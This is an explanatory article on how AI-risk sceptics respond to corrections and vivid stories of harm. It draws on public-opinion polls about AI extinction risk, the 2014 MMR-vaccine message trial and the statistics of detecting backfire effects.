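# How corrections and vivid stories of harm affect people who doubt the risks of AI

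## Who the sceptics are and what the messages try to change

People who want to convince others of a danger usually either correct a false belief or tell a vivid story about someone the danger has hurt. Health campaigners have long used both methods, especially for vaccines, and people who worry about advanced AI now use them too. The practical question is whether such messages help or backfire with the people least inclined to agree. A 2014 trial of messages about the measles vaccine suggested that both methods can backfire, and people who write about persuasion often cite its result as a general rule.

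People disagree most sharply about *existential risk* from AI, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. An *AI-risk sceptic* is someone who thinks serious harm or extinction from AI is unlikely or not worth acting on.

### What a message can change

Suppose a woman thinks that an AI system can do only what its programmers told it to do. This is a *belief*, something she holds to be true. A *correction* is a message in which the sender states that a specific belief is false and gives the evidence. An engineer might explain to her that companies train these systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out their rules, and that the systems sometimes do things nobody intended. She may also dislike the idea of strict rules for AI companies. This is an *attitude*, how favourably she regards something. If she plans to vote against a candidate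 who promises such rules, that is an *intention*, what she says she will do. The engineer could change her belief about programming without changing how she plans to vote.

A *vivid harm narrative* is a concrete, emotional account of harm to a particular person or in a particular event, such as a father's story of the phone call in which a scammer used AI to imitate his daughter's voice. The father can try to make his listeners feel that the danger is real without disputing anything they believe.

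A message *backfires* when it moves people away from its conclusion, compared with people who did not get it. Suppose 1,000 people read a warning about AI and 1,000 similar people read nothing. If the readers afterwards put the chance of a catastrophe at 8% on average and the others put it at 12%, the warning backfired. If both groups average 12%, the warning failed but did not backfire. The warning also fails if a sceptic scoffs at it and stays as doubtful as before, though its writer may think it backfired.

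The usual explanation for backfire is *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to protect a conclusion one already favours. A software developer with stock options in an AI company, for example, might read a report on AI accidents and look only for its mistakes. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists such conflicts of interest as one cause of doubt among AI researchers. He also cites Baum's suggestion that some people may reject even true information about machines that outperform them, because such machines threaten their sense of their own worth. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is grave, offers these as possible causes and does not measure how common they are. Someone who discounts a warning because she distrusts its source may look like a motivated reasoner but be weighing the evidence sensibly.

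### The reasons people give

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found at the time that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then recruited 1,101 new American respondents through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and asked them whether they agreed and why. It grouped the comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under more than one.

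| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What people had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change, nuclear war and other dangers that seem more immediate |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Often a bare denial, sometimes with concern about lesser harms |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI cannot do this today, so there is no need to worry today |
| People will keep control | 8.8% | AI does nothing without an instruction, or governments will regulate it |
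| The benefits | 8.8% | AI will improve daily life, or even help humanity survive |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | AI has no feelings, sentience or will of its own |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Two respondents |

A correction can only address a false belief, and most of these reasons do not involve one. The best candidates are the comments about control, capability and bodies, which together make up at most about 14% of the total. Rethink Priorities thought that many of the comments about control rested on factual confusion, but left open whether clearing it up would reduce anyone's opposition. Someone who would rather see governments deal with climate change first may have made no factual mistake. The "not yet" group is harder to classify. Its members were right that the AI of 2023 could not wipe out humanity, but a campaigner would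 dispute that this justifies doing nothing. Yampolskiy argues that making more powerful systems safe may take longer than building them, so a distant danger can still call for early work. A sceptic can understand this argument about planning and still disagree with it.

The small share for science fiction is a little surprising, given how often the films come up. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom pollsters interviewed in 2026, brought up *Terminator* himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He did so without scoffing, and his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

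The younger half of the sample gave other priorities as a reason more often than the older half did (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities had not set out to test this difference and asked for a larger study to confirm it. It also warned that people may not know why they hold their views and may make up reasons afterwards. If so, answering the stated reason would leave the doubt in place. The respondents were paid survey-takers in 2023, before the widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents in 2026, so the percentages are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

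Some people accept that AI is dangerous but worry more about people misusing it than about AI itself. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults from 30 September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A story about a rogue AI may not move the larger group, for reasons that have little to do with doubting AI's power.

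The 2023 themes don't include the suspicion that the warnings serve the companies. AI executives describe a catastrophe and then raise money to build the technology that might cause it. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called their talk "part fundraising" and also attributed it to self-justification and a little ego. The same article acknowledges that the executives may simply be honest. The French company Mistral, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and so has its own interest in criticising them, has accused both of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition, as Clubic reported in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*.

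This suspicion is common but a minority view. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that in a September 2026 poll by the firm Public First for the news site Politico, 26% of Americans called the executives' warnings a marketing strategy and about half thought them sincere. Many more distrust the executives themselves. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. For people who distrust these leaders, a company's own scientists are the wrong source for a correction.

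### How many people doubt, and who they are

Roughly a quarter of Americans have little or no concern that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University found that 14% were not so concerned and 11% not at all concerned, while 35% were somewhat concerned and 38% very concerned. Public First got a similar figure with a different question. Of its 2,064 American respondents, 15% saw a very small risk that AI would destroy humanity and 7% saw none, while 63% put the risk at moderate or higher, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*.

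More people count as sceptics when they are asked how likely a harm is than when they are asked how worried they are. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, so nearly three-quarters did not say this was likely. Part of the difference may come from the date, since the autumn polls followed a run of public warnings, but people can easily be concerned about something they think improbable. A study that selects sceptics by their lack of worry will therefore test a smaller and probably more stubborn group than one that selects them by their forecasts.

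Public First also polled in Britain. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 22% and 33% of people in each of the six countries called the risk very low or saw none, so the American figure is at the bottom of the range. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk. Clubic noted that the share was clearly lower only in Germany and Spain, so the British figure is close to the French one.

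Concern about AI ending humanity now differs by political leaning in the United States, which it did not in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. The gap arose because liberals grew more worried, while conservative concern barely changed over three years of warnings. This is no sign that the warnings backfired, but polls could not detect a backfire without a comparison group that heard no warnings. Conservatives had earlier been more wary on some questions. Castelo and Ward's *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that more conservative Americans saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI, though neither of those concerns extinction.

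Party is still a poor way to find sceptics. In the Public First poll, about six in ten 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with about seven in ten Harris voters. A researcher who treated Republicans as the sceptical audience would mostly be studying people who already take the danger seriously.

Women are probably less sceptical than men. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* reports that finding from a February 2026 survey about AI's effects over the next twenty years. Women also saw more risk in AI than men did among Castelo and Ward's respondents, and Rethink Priorities' earlier surveys found women more likely to expect harm and to support a pause. These questions are about AI's effects in general, so it is uncertain how large any gap is in views about extinction.

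The evidence on whether using AI makes people doubt its risks is indirect. In a YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, and 45% were not. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. Fewer of them were undecided, so familiarity with technology seems to go with having an opinion more than with doubt. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four people in Britain told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings. People are not always good judges of why they changed a habit. But if even some of them are right, finding more doubters among heavy users would not show that using AI makes people doubt, since worried people may already have cut down.

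### Doubting extinction and opposing regulation

Many people who doubt that AI threatens human survival still support regulating it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Since 25% were unconcerned about human survival, at least 11% of all respondents must have been unconcerned and still supported the standards. Their reasons could be jobs, privacy, fraud or distrust of the companies. Regulation is also popular in Britain, where LBC reported that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less.

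Some people also want AI development to continue even though they have not dismissed the danger. In the Public First poll, which The Blaze reported in *Poll* (2026), 31% of Americans wanted the development of more powerful AI to continue but only 22% saw little or no risk, so at least 9% of respondents held this combination of views. Competition is one likely reason. Nearly half of Trump's voters said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping the lead meant taking risks. Others accept the danger but give it little weight. In the voter poll that Jain described, only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

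These groups are different audiences for a message. Someone who has never believed that AI poses an extinction risk but wants safety standards already holds the policy view many campaigners want, and arguing with him about extinction could at best change a belief that his policy view doesn't depend on. A voter who thinks the danger is serious but still wants to develop AI faster than China has no false belief about extinction to correct, and a story of harm would illustrate a danger he already accepts.

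## The 2014 trial of measles-vaccine messages

The 2014 trial tested messages about the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper that linked the vaccine to autism, and later retracted it. Vaccination fell in Britain but not in the United States, according to *A nice empirical study of vaccine risk communication*, a commentary on the trial by the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people judge risks. Many American parents still had doubts. In *Why Facts and Science Don’t Always Change People’s Minds*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan cites a survey in which 90% of parents agreed that vaccines are a good way to protect children from disease, but 54% were concerned about serious adverse effects and 25% thought that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children.

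Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested four messages on American parents. Nyhan and Reifler had already seen a correction backfire in a political experiment. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, compared with 32% of those who did not. The team expected that a correction would likewise make the parents with the least favourable view of vaccines believe more strongly that vaccines cause autism and intend to vaccinate less.

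The researchers had more hope for messages about the diseases. In *Lessons learned from social science experiments*, Reifler (2015) explains that the trial drew partly on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a treatment that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But if a doctor says that 400 will die under the same treatment, most people prefer the gamble. People accept bigger risks when they are thinking about losses, so a mother who has just read what measles can do to a child should be more willing to accept whatever risk she sees in the vaccine.

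### What the parents read and answered

The parents belonged to a survey panel that the firm Knowledge Networks had recruited from random telephone numbers and addresses, so they resembled American parents in general. The researchers first asked about vaccines in June 2011, and 2,299 parents with a child under 18 at home answered. The second wave came typically twelve days later, so that the early questions would not influence the later answers, and ended in early July. In this wave, the survey software randomly assigned a text to each of the 1,759 parents who returned.

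The 340 parents who got the autism correction read that the vaccine is safe and effective and that experts do not blame it for the rise in autism. The text listed three studies, one of which followed more than 500,000 children. Another 337 parents read about the risks of the diseases the vaccine can prevent, from rash and fever to brain damage and death.

A group of 371 parents read a story by Megan Campbell, whose ten-month-old son caught measles from another child in a paediatrician's waiting room. His fever reached 106°F (about 41°C), and his parents spent three days in hospital fearing that he would die. He recovered. The boy was too young for the vaccine, which American children usually first get at the age of one, so the story was not about a parent who had refused it.

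Another 337 parents saw photographs of children with measles, mumps or rubella. The remaining 374, the control group, read about the costs and benefits of feeding wild birds. The researchers took the three pro-vaccine texts almost word for word from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, and the photographs from a state health department. All four pro-vaccine messages opened with the same instruction that all children should be vaccinated.

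Everyone then answered two questions about their beliefs, on whether some vaccines cause autism in healthy children and how likely children are to suffer serious side effects from the MMR vaccine. The last question, about intention, was how likely they would be to give the vaccine to another child if they had one.

To see whether doubters reacted differently, the researchers divided the parents into three groups by their average answer to eight statements about vaccines in the first wave. The scale ran from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most favourable. The least favourable group averaged 3.0, the middle group 3.8 and the most favourable group 4.4. The researchers call these groups thirds, but the least favourable one contained 39% of the parents who answered the question about intention (678 of 1,751).

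### What happened to beliefs and intentions

The researchers reported each effect as an *odds ratio*. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio divides the odds after a message by the odds after the text on bird feeding. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the message moved answers down the scale. The brackets hold the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with the message having no effect.

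| Message | Belief that vaccines cause autism | Belief in serious side effects | Intention to vaccinate, all parents | Intention to vaccinate, least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism correction | 0.55 (0.38–0.79) | 0.81 (0.57–1.15) | 0.52 (0.32–0.84) | 0.36 (0.20–0.64) |
| Disease risks | 1.15 (0.79–1.67) | 0.93 (0.65–1.35) | 0.98 (0.54–1.77) | 0.96 (0.50–1.86) |
| Mother's story | 1.35 (0.91–2.01) | 1.92 (1.33–2.77) | 1.09 (0.62–1.94) | 0.87 (0.45–1.68) |
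| Pictures | 1.47 (1.02–2.13) | 1.18 (0.82–1.69) | 1.29 (0.73–2.26) | 1.20 (0.64–2.26) |

Among the least favourable parents in the control group, an estimated 70% were very likely to vaccinate another child, which gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Multiplying these by the correction's odds ratio of 0.36 gives odds of 0.84, or a chance of about 46% (0.84/1.84). The researchers' own estimate, from unrounded numbers, is 45%. This is a large fall, but its size is uncertain. Starting from the same 70%, the two ends of the interval would put the share at about 32% and 60%.

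The trial became famous for this backfire, but the correction also made parents less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. In the group least favourable to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed with the claim fell from 8.9% to 5.1%. The researchers had correctly expected the correction to weaken parents' intention to vaccinate, but they had also expected it to strengthen the false belief.

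The mother's story raised belief in serious side effects. Among the parents least favourable to vaccines, the estimated share who thought such effects very likely rose from 7.7% to 13.8%. The story did not measurably change anyone's intention to vaccinate. The pictures raised the belief that vaccines cause autism, with strong agreement rising from 8.9% to 12.6%. This finding is less certain, because its confidence interval starts at 1.02, where 1 would mean no effect, and the researchers detected no effect on the autism belief when they tested the three disease messages together. They also concluded that the pictures raised belief in side effects, but their figures do not support this.

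None of the disease messages measurably lowered intention to vaccinate, in the whole sample or in any of the attitude groups. Nyhan and colleagues nevertheless warn in their abstract that attempts to raise concern about the diseases may be "especially likely to be counterproductive". That fairly describes the story's effect on beliefs, but not the findings on intention. The data could not rule out a drop in intention, however. In the least favourable group, the interval for the story runs from about 51%, which would be a fall, to about 80%, which would be a rise.

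### What the retellings miss

The affected parents were lukewarm about vaccines. Their average of 3.0 was the middle of a scale from 1 to 5, and without a correction most of them were very likely to vaccinate another child. Journalists mostly described them as committed opponents of vaccines, as in the headlines of TIME's *Nothing, Not Even Hard Facts, Can Make Anti-Vaxxers Change Their Minds* (2014) and Scientific American's *Antivaccination Parents Dig In Heels Even after Receiving Medical Info* (2014). Nyhan (2014), in *New NYT*, described them more accurately as having "mixed or negative feelings" about vaccines.

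We can learn very little from the trial about parents who refuse all vaccines. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that under 1% of American children had parents who allowed none of the recommended vaccines, so a representative sample of 1,759 parents would include fewer than about 18 such people. The researchers divided the sample among five texts, so perhaps three or four of these parents read the correction.

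Most of the lukewarm parents were probably not lukewarm because they believed that vaccines cause autism. In the control group, only 8.9% of them strongly agreed with that claim, though others agreed less firmly. The attitude scale also covered topics such as side effects and whether children still need vaccines against diseases that have become rare, so a parent could score 3.0 without ever having thought that vaccines cause autism. For such a parent, the text corrected a belief she did not hold.

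Another common error is to assume that the story and the pictures affected sceptics in particular. Dartmouth (2014), Nyhan's university, summarised an NBC News article as reporting that the messages "increased fears among wary parents". The researchers tested whether the messages changed beliefs differently across the three attitude groups and detected no difference for any message. This result gives no reason to think that vivid stories are especially risky with sceptics, though it does not prove that the groups reacted alike.

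The rise from 7.7% to 13.8% is an estimate for the least favourable parents, but it does not show that the story affected them more than others, because the researchers assumed the same odds ratio in every group when they calculated it. Mother Jones' *Study* wrongly gave these figures as if they applied to everyone who read the story. Nyhan and colleagues themselves added to the confusion by writing that emotive stories could increase worry about vaccine safety among parents who already hesitate. That may be true, but they had not shown that the effect is larger in hesitant parents than in others.

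Some summaries also mixed up the messages or their effects. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, credited the messages as a whole with reducing the belief that the vaccine causes autism, though only the correction did so. TIME described all four messages as arguments that vaccination is safe, but three were about the danger of the diseases. Dartmouth's summary of a New Yorker article could leave readers thinking that the facts about autism had strengthened the false belief in some parents, when the pictures had done so.

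This leaves the correction's effect on intention as the trial's only evidence that sceptics react differently from other people. A difference between a message's effects in two groups is called an *interaction*, and establishing one requires comparing the two effects directly. Finding a clear drop among the least favourable parents and no clear drop among the rest is not enough. The researchers made the direct comparison and found that the correction's odds ratio was 8.27 times as high in the most favourable group as in the least favourable one, with an interval from 1.19 to 57.49. The difference was statistically significant by the usual test, but it could be anything from slight to very large.

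The interval is wide partly because nearly all of the most favourable parents already planned to vaccinate. A message could hardly raise their intention, and a few unusual answers could swing the estimate. The least favourable group was also small. If the software spread its members evenly, about 130 of them read the correction and about 145 read about birds. Reifler later advised researchers to keep experiments simple and warned that complicated designs are a particular problem when an effect may depend on people's attitudes.

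### What the parents' answers can show about vaccination

The researchers relied on parents' answers and did not check who later vaccinated. The question was also hypothetical for many of the parents. About 80% were 30 or older and about 40% were over 40, so, as the Cultural Cognition Project points out, many would never again have to decide about a baby's first dose. In its view, such parents are mainly expressing a general feeling about vaccines. If so, the correction made parents who were already unenthusiastic about vaccination feel less favourable towards it for the few minutes of the survey. That is still a bad result for a health campaign, but it is much less serious than parents refusing the vaccine.

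The researchers did not attribute the messages to anyone either, although the correction mentioned experts at the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics. In survey results that Nyhan shows, 76% of parents trusted their child's doctor a lot on vaccine safety, compared with 23% for government vaccine experts. The researchers suggested testing whether the same facts would have a different effect coming from a familiar paediatrician. But distrust did not clearly explain the trial's results. The researchers checked, as planned in advance, whether parents who trusted health professionals and institutions reacted differently, and found no consistent pattern.

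Nyhan's interpretation was more cautious than the headlines. He told Mother Jones that the results did not mean officials should stop explaining why vaccines are a good idea, only that they should test their messages first. He and Reifler later ran a similar experiment with the flu vaccine, and other teams repeated the test of the autism correction.

### Two explanations that nobody had tested

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that parents accepted the correction but became less willing to vaccinate because of motivated reasoning. The parents defended their dislike of vaccines by calling other objections to mind. For example, a father might worry about autism and also think that doctors give babies too many injections at once. When he reads that vaccines do not cause autism, he drops that worry but starts thinking about the injections, and his doubts end up stronger than before.

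The trial could not confirm this explanation, because nobody asked the parents what they were thinking as they answered. One result counts slightly against it. If parents had recalled other objections, they might have rated serious side effects as more likely, but the correction did not raise that belief. However, this result covers all the parents together, and the lukewarm ones may have had objections unrelated to side effects. Annoyance at the instruction to vaccinate cannot by itself explain the drop in intention, since the other three messages opened with the same instruction and did not measurably lower intention.

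Vedantam (2014) gave a more personal version of this explanation on American radio, in *When It Comes To Vaccines, Science Can Run Into A Brick Wall*. He said people may accept that unwelcome information is true, but it hurts their self-esteem or sense of identity, so they respond with other arguments against it. The trial did not measure self-esteem or identity. If his explanation is right, having parents reflect on their values before they read a correction should help. Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) tried this in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, and it did not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents with negative attitudes.

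The researchers proposed *danger priming*, in which talk of one danger makes people rate another higher, to explain the effects of the story and the pictures. Nyhan told Mother Jones that after reading about or seeing sick children, people may find it easier to imagine other health risks to children, including rare side effects of vaccines.

The researchers did not test danger priming directly either. They could have asked parents how easily they could imagine a child falling ill, or whether the story also made them more afraid of other dangers, such as road accidents. Without such questions, danger priming is only a plausible explanation for two results that do not match well. The story measurably raised the belief in side effects but not the belief about autism, while the pictures raised the belief about autism but not the belief in side effects. The plain list of disease risks mentioned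 brain damage and death but raised neither belief, so danger priming, if it occurred, probably depended on vivid detail.

The Cultural Cognition Project's alternative explanation for the story's effect fits the texts poorly. The Project argued that people judge risks partly by how others react, so a reassuring message can backfire by revealing that other people are worried. But the mother's story did not mention anyone who was afraid of the vaccine. The correction mentioned parents who worry that the vaccine causes autism, yet it did not raise belief in side effects.

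## How a backfire is measured and how it can be mistaken

Researchers usually test for a backfire by deciding at random who gets the message. The effect in a group is then a simple subtraction, and so is the interaction:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

interaction = effect in sceptics − effect in everyone else

Researchers should identify the sceptics before anyone sees the message, since otherwise the message itself can change who counts as one.

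Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 100, and researchers test a warning that is meant to raise it. Without the warning, sceptics average 20 and other people average 60. People often confuse the following four results.

| Result | Sceptics who got the warning | Others who got the warning | Effect in sceptics | Effect in others | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
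| Smaller effect in sceptics | 22 | 68 | +2 | +8 | −6 |
| Backfire in sceptics only | 15 | 68 | −5 | +8 | −13 |
| Backfire in everyone | 15 | 55 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A negative interaction between a message and scepticism does not prove a backfire, because sceptics may have moved in the same direction as other people, but less. A message can also backfire without any interaction, if it lowers everyone's concern equally. A campaign can even look like a success when it has backfired among sceptics, because if they are only a quarter of the audience, average concern can rise while theirs falls.

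Whether a correction counts as a backfire also depends on what researchers measure. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) defines a backfire as a correction that makes people believe the misconception more. By that definition, the autism correction in the 2014 trial did not backfire, though the review also counts its effect on intention as a backfire.

### How many people a study needs

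Researchers often express effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation of concern is 25 points, a drop of 5 points is an effect of 0.2. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is about

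n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.2 therefore takes about 393 people with the message and 393 without.

An interaction is harder to detect because it combines four averages, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. To detect a difference of 0.2 between one message's effect on sceptics and its effect on others, researchers need about 785 people in each of four cells, or about 3,140 in all.

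The 2014 trial divided 1,759 parents among five texts and three attitude groups, an average of about 117 per cell. Comparing two cells of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.37 standard deviations. Testing whether a text's effect differs between two attitude groups takes four cells, and the difference must be about 0.52 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The group with the least favourable attitudes had about 136 parents per text, enough to detect an effect of 0.34 with the same power. These figures are approximate because Nyhan and colleagues analysed odds rather than averages.

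The correction's odds ratio of 0.36 among these parents is equivalent to a drop in intention of about 0.56 standard deviations, using a common conversion (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, divided by 1.81). A trial of this size could detect a drop that large, but the true drop may well have been smaller. With 136 people per cell, a difference has to reach about 0.24 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the correction really lowered intention by 0.1 standard deviations, any significant drop would have overstated the effect more than twofold.

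Small studies that find no backfire deserve the same caution. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) looked for backfire in the most vaccine-hesitant third of its participants and found none. That third had about 25 people per message, only enough to detect effects of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The researchers acknowledged that they could have missed small effects.

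### Why sceptics drift towards the average

Some researchers skip the comparison group and question the same people before and after a message. This is a *pre-post design*, and it is especially misleading with sceptics because of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give less extreme second ones. A man who rates his concern at 20 may really be a sceptic, but he may also have misread the question or answered just after his phone's AI assistant did something stupid. He probably won't have the same bad luck twice. If the average and spread of answers stay the same, his expected second answer is

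E[post | pre] = mean + r × (pre − mean)

where *pre* and *post* are the first and second answers and r is the *retest correlation*, which is 1 if people's two answers line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With a mean of 60 and a retest correlation of 0.7, people who start at 20 will average

60 + 0.7 × (20 − 60) = 32

the second time. They have become 12 points more concerned without getting any message. If r is only 0.4, they rise to 44. Even at 0.85 they rise to 26.

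Suppose a campaigner recruits people who scored 20, shows them a film about AI and asks them again. If the film does nothing, they average 32 the second time, and he reports a gain of 12 points. If the film lowers their concern by 5 points, they average 27, and he still reports a gain of 7. He would discover the backfire only if he had randomly kept some of the sceptics from seeing the film, since they would average 32 without it.

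The same drift can make a harmless correction look as if it backfired. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that when researchers measure belief in a myth twice, people who barely believed it at first tend to score higher the second time. They describe an experiment by Horne and colleagues that appeared to show a backfire among the people most favourable to vaccines. Horne's team attributed this to regression to the mean.

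Regression to the mean cannot explain the backfire in the 2014 trial, because it should have affected control-group parents with equally unfavourable attitudes in the same way.

Answers can also shift for other reasons. In the experiment by Ecker and colleagues, the control group saw no correction, only advice on avoiding medical errors, but their misperceptions about vaccines still fell measurably. Of these people, 54% moved towards the facts and 20% moved away from them. Regression to the mean does not explain the fall in the group's average, because the group was not selected for extreme answers. Perhaps answering a long series of questions about vaccines made people think again. Misperceptions also fell among people who saw an infographic or frightening pictures, but not measurably more than in the control group. Without that group, the researchers might have concluded that both messages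 worked.

The strongest design therefore measures everyone twice and randomly decides who gets the message in between. It also needs fewer people, because researchers can adjust for each person's first answer. The adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and second answers. With a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 people per arm instead of 393. People might stick to their first answer to look consistent, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues think this matters little, because studies that ask twice find changes in belief about as large as studies that ask once.

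### Unreliable questions

A question is *reliable* if people whose views have not changed give much the same answer when asked again. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a usual minimum of 0.70 for the retest correlation of a single question, but few misinformation researchers report this figure. In their 2020 review, 81% of the backfires came from single-question measures. That may be because most researchers ask only one question, but backfires were also more frequent on those measures, appearing on 37% of them and only 8% of measures with several questions. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

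Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested the connection more directly. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, including the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Some participants then read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers counted how many people raised their belief in a claim by two points or more. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of people did so for each claim after reading a correction, compared with 24.0% of those who read none. The pattern was the same in the second experiment.

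People seemed to backfire more on claims that were measured with less reliable questions. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. People did not backfire more often on claims they considered important or believed strongly. This is some evidence against motivated reasoning, which should be strongest where people care most. The result for strongly believed claims is weaker evidence, though, because someone who starts at 9 out of 10 cannot rise by two points.

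The link with reliability is also partly arithmetic, because when people answer a question erratically, more of them will move by two points in either direction. The experiments are a good reason to distrust any study that counts individuals whose answers moved the wrong way. They are a weaker reason to distrust a randomised comparison of averages, because random error does not favour either group and only makes the comparison less precise.

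Survey answers can be unreliable because the question is bad or because people have no settled view. In these experiments, questions about unfamiliar claims were less reliable than questions about familiar ones. Surveys about AI are likely to have the same problem. Someone who has never thought about the chance of human extinction might say 5% on Monday and 20% on Thursday without having learned anything in between.

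Researchers can make up for an unreliable question by recruiting more people. If 393 people per arm would be enough with perfect answers, about 561 per arm are needed at a reliability of 0.7 and 786 at 0.5. It is cheaper to ask several questions and average the answers. If five questions each have a reliability of 0.4 and all measure the same thing, their average has a reliability of about 0.77. If the questions measure different things, averaging can hide an effect. Nyhan and colleagues might have found no effect if they had averaged parents' answers about autism with their answers about whether they intended to vaccinate.

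### Many groups, many tests

If a message has no effect, the usual test still has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant backfire. Four messages and three attitude groups allow 12 tests, and the chance of at least one false backfire among them is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. With three outcomes there are 36 tests, and the chance is about 60%. The true chances are somewhat lower because these figures treat the tests as independent and in practice they overlap, but a researcher who runs enough tests will probably find a false backfire in some group.

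Marmite is an example. In the second experiment, people who had read the correction three weeks earlier believed the claim about meat significantly more than the control group had when they first saw it. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for having tested 21 claims.

In 2020, Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed backfires from corrections that challenged people's values or politics. Most appeared only in subgroups, which differed from study to study. They included people worried about vaccine side effects, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and well-informed supporters of the politician Sarah Palin. This variation could mean that each topic has its own resistant audience, but chance would produce a similar mixture, and nobody has systematically found backfires in the same subgroups. The 2014 trial is less open to this criticism than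 most, because the researchers had predicted the drop in intention.

Researchers who use several kinds of measure also have more chances to find a backfire. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, people whom the researchers had made sceptical of a correction showed a backfire when they answered in their own words, relying more on the false information, but not when they gave ratings on a scale.

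### When answers cannot move, or move to please

Someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 0% cannot lower that estimate, even if a warning annoys her. This is a *floor effect*, and it can hide a backfire among the doubters researchers want to study. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top of the scale. If a film would raise everyone's concern by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but half the audience already stands at 95, that half can rise by only 5. The film will then seem to work twice as well on everyone else.

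Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure belief. Suppose a warning doubles everyone's estimate of the odds of extinction. A sceptic goes from 1% to about 2%, and a worried person goes from 50% to about 67%. The warning had the same effect on both people when measured in odds, but it hardly affected the sceptic when measured in percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, so a report that the warning "worked less well on sceptics" should say which scale it uses.

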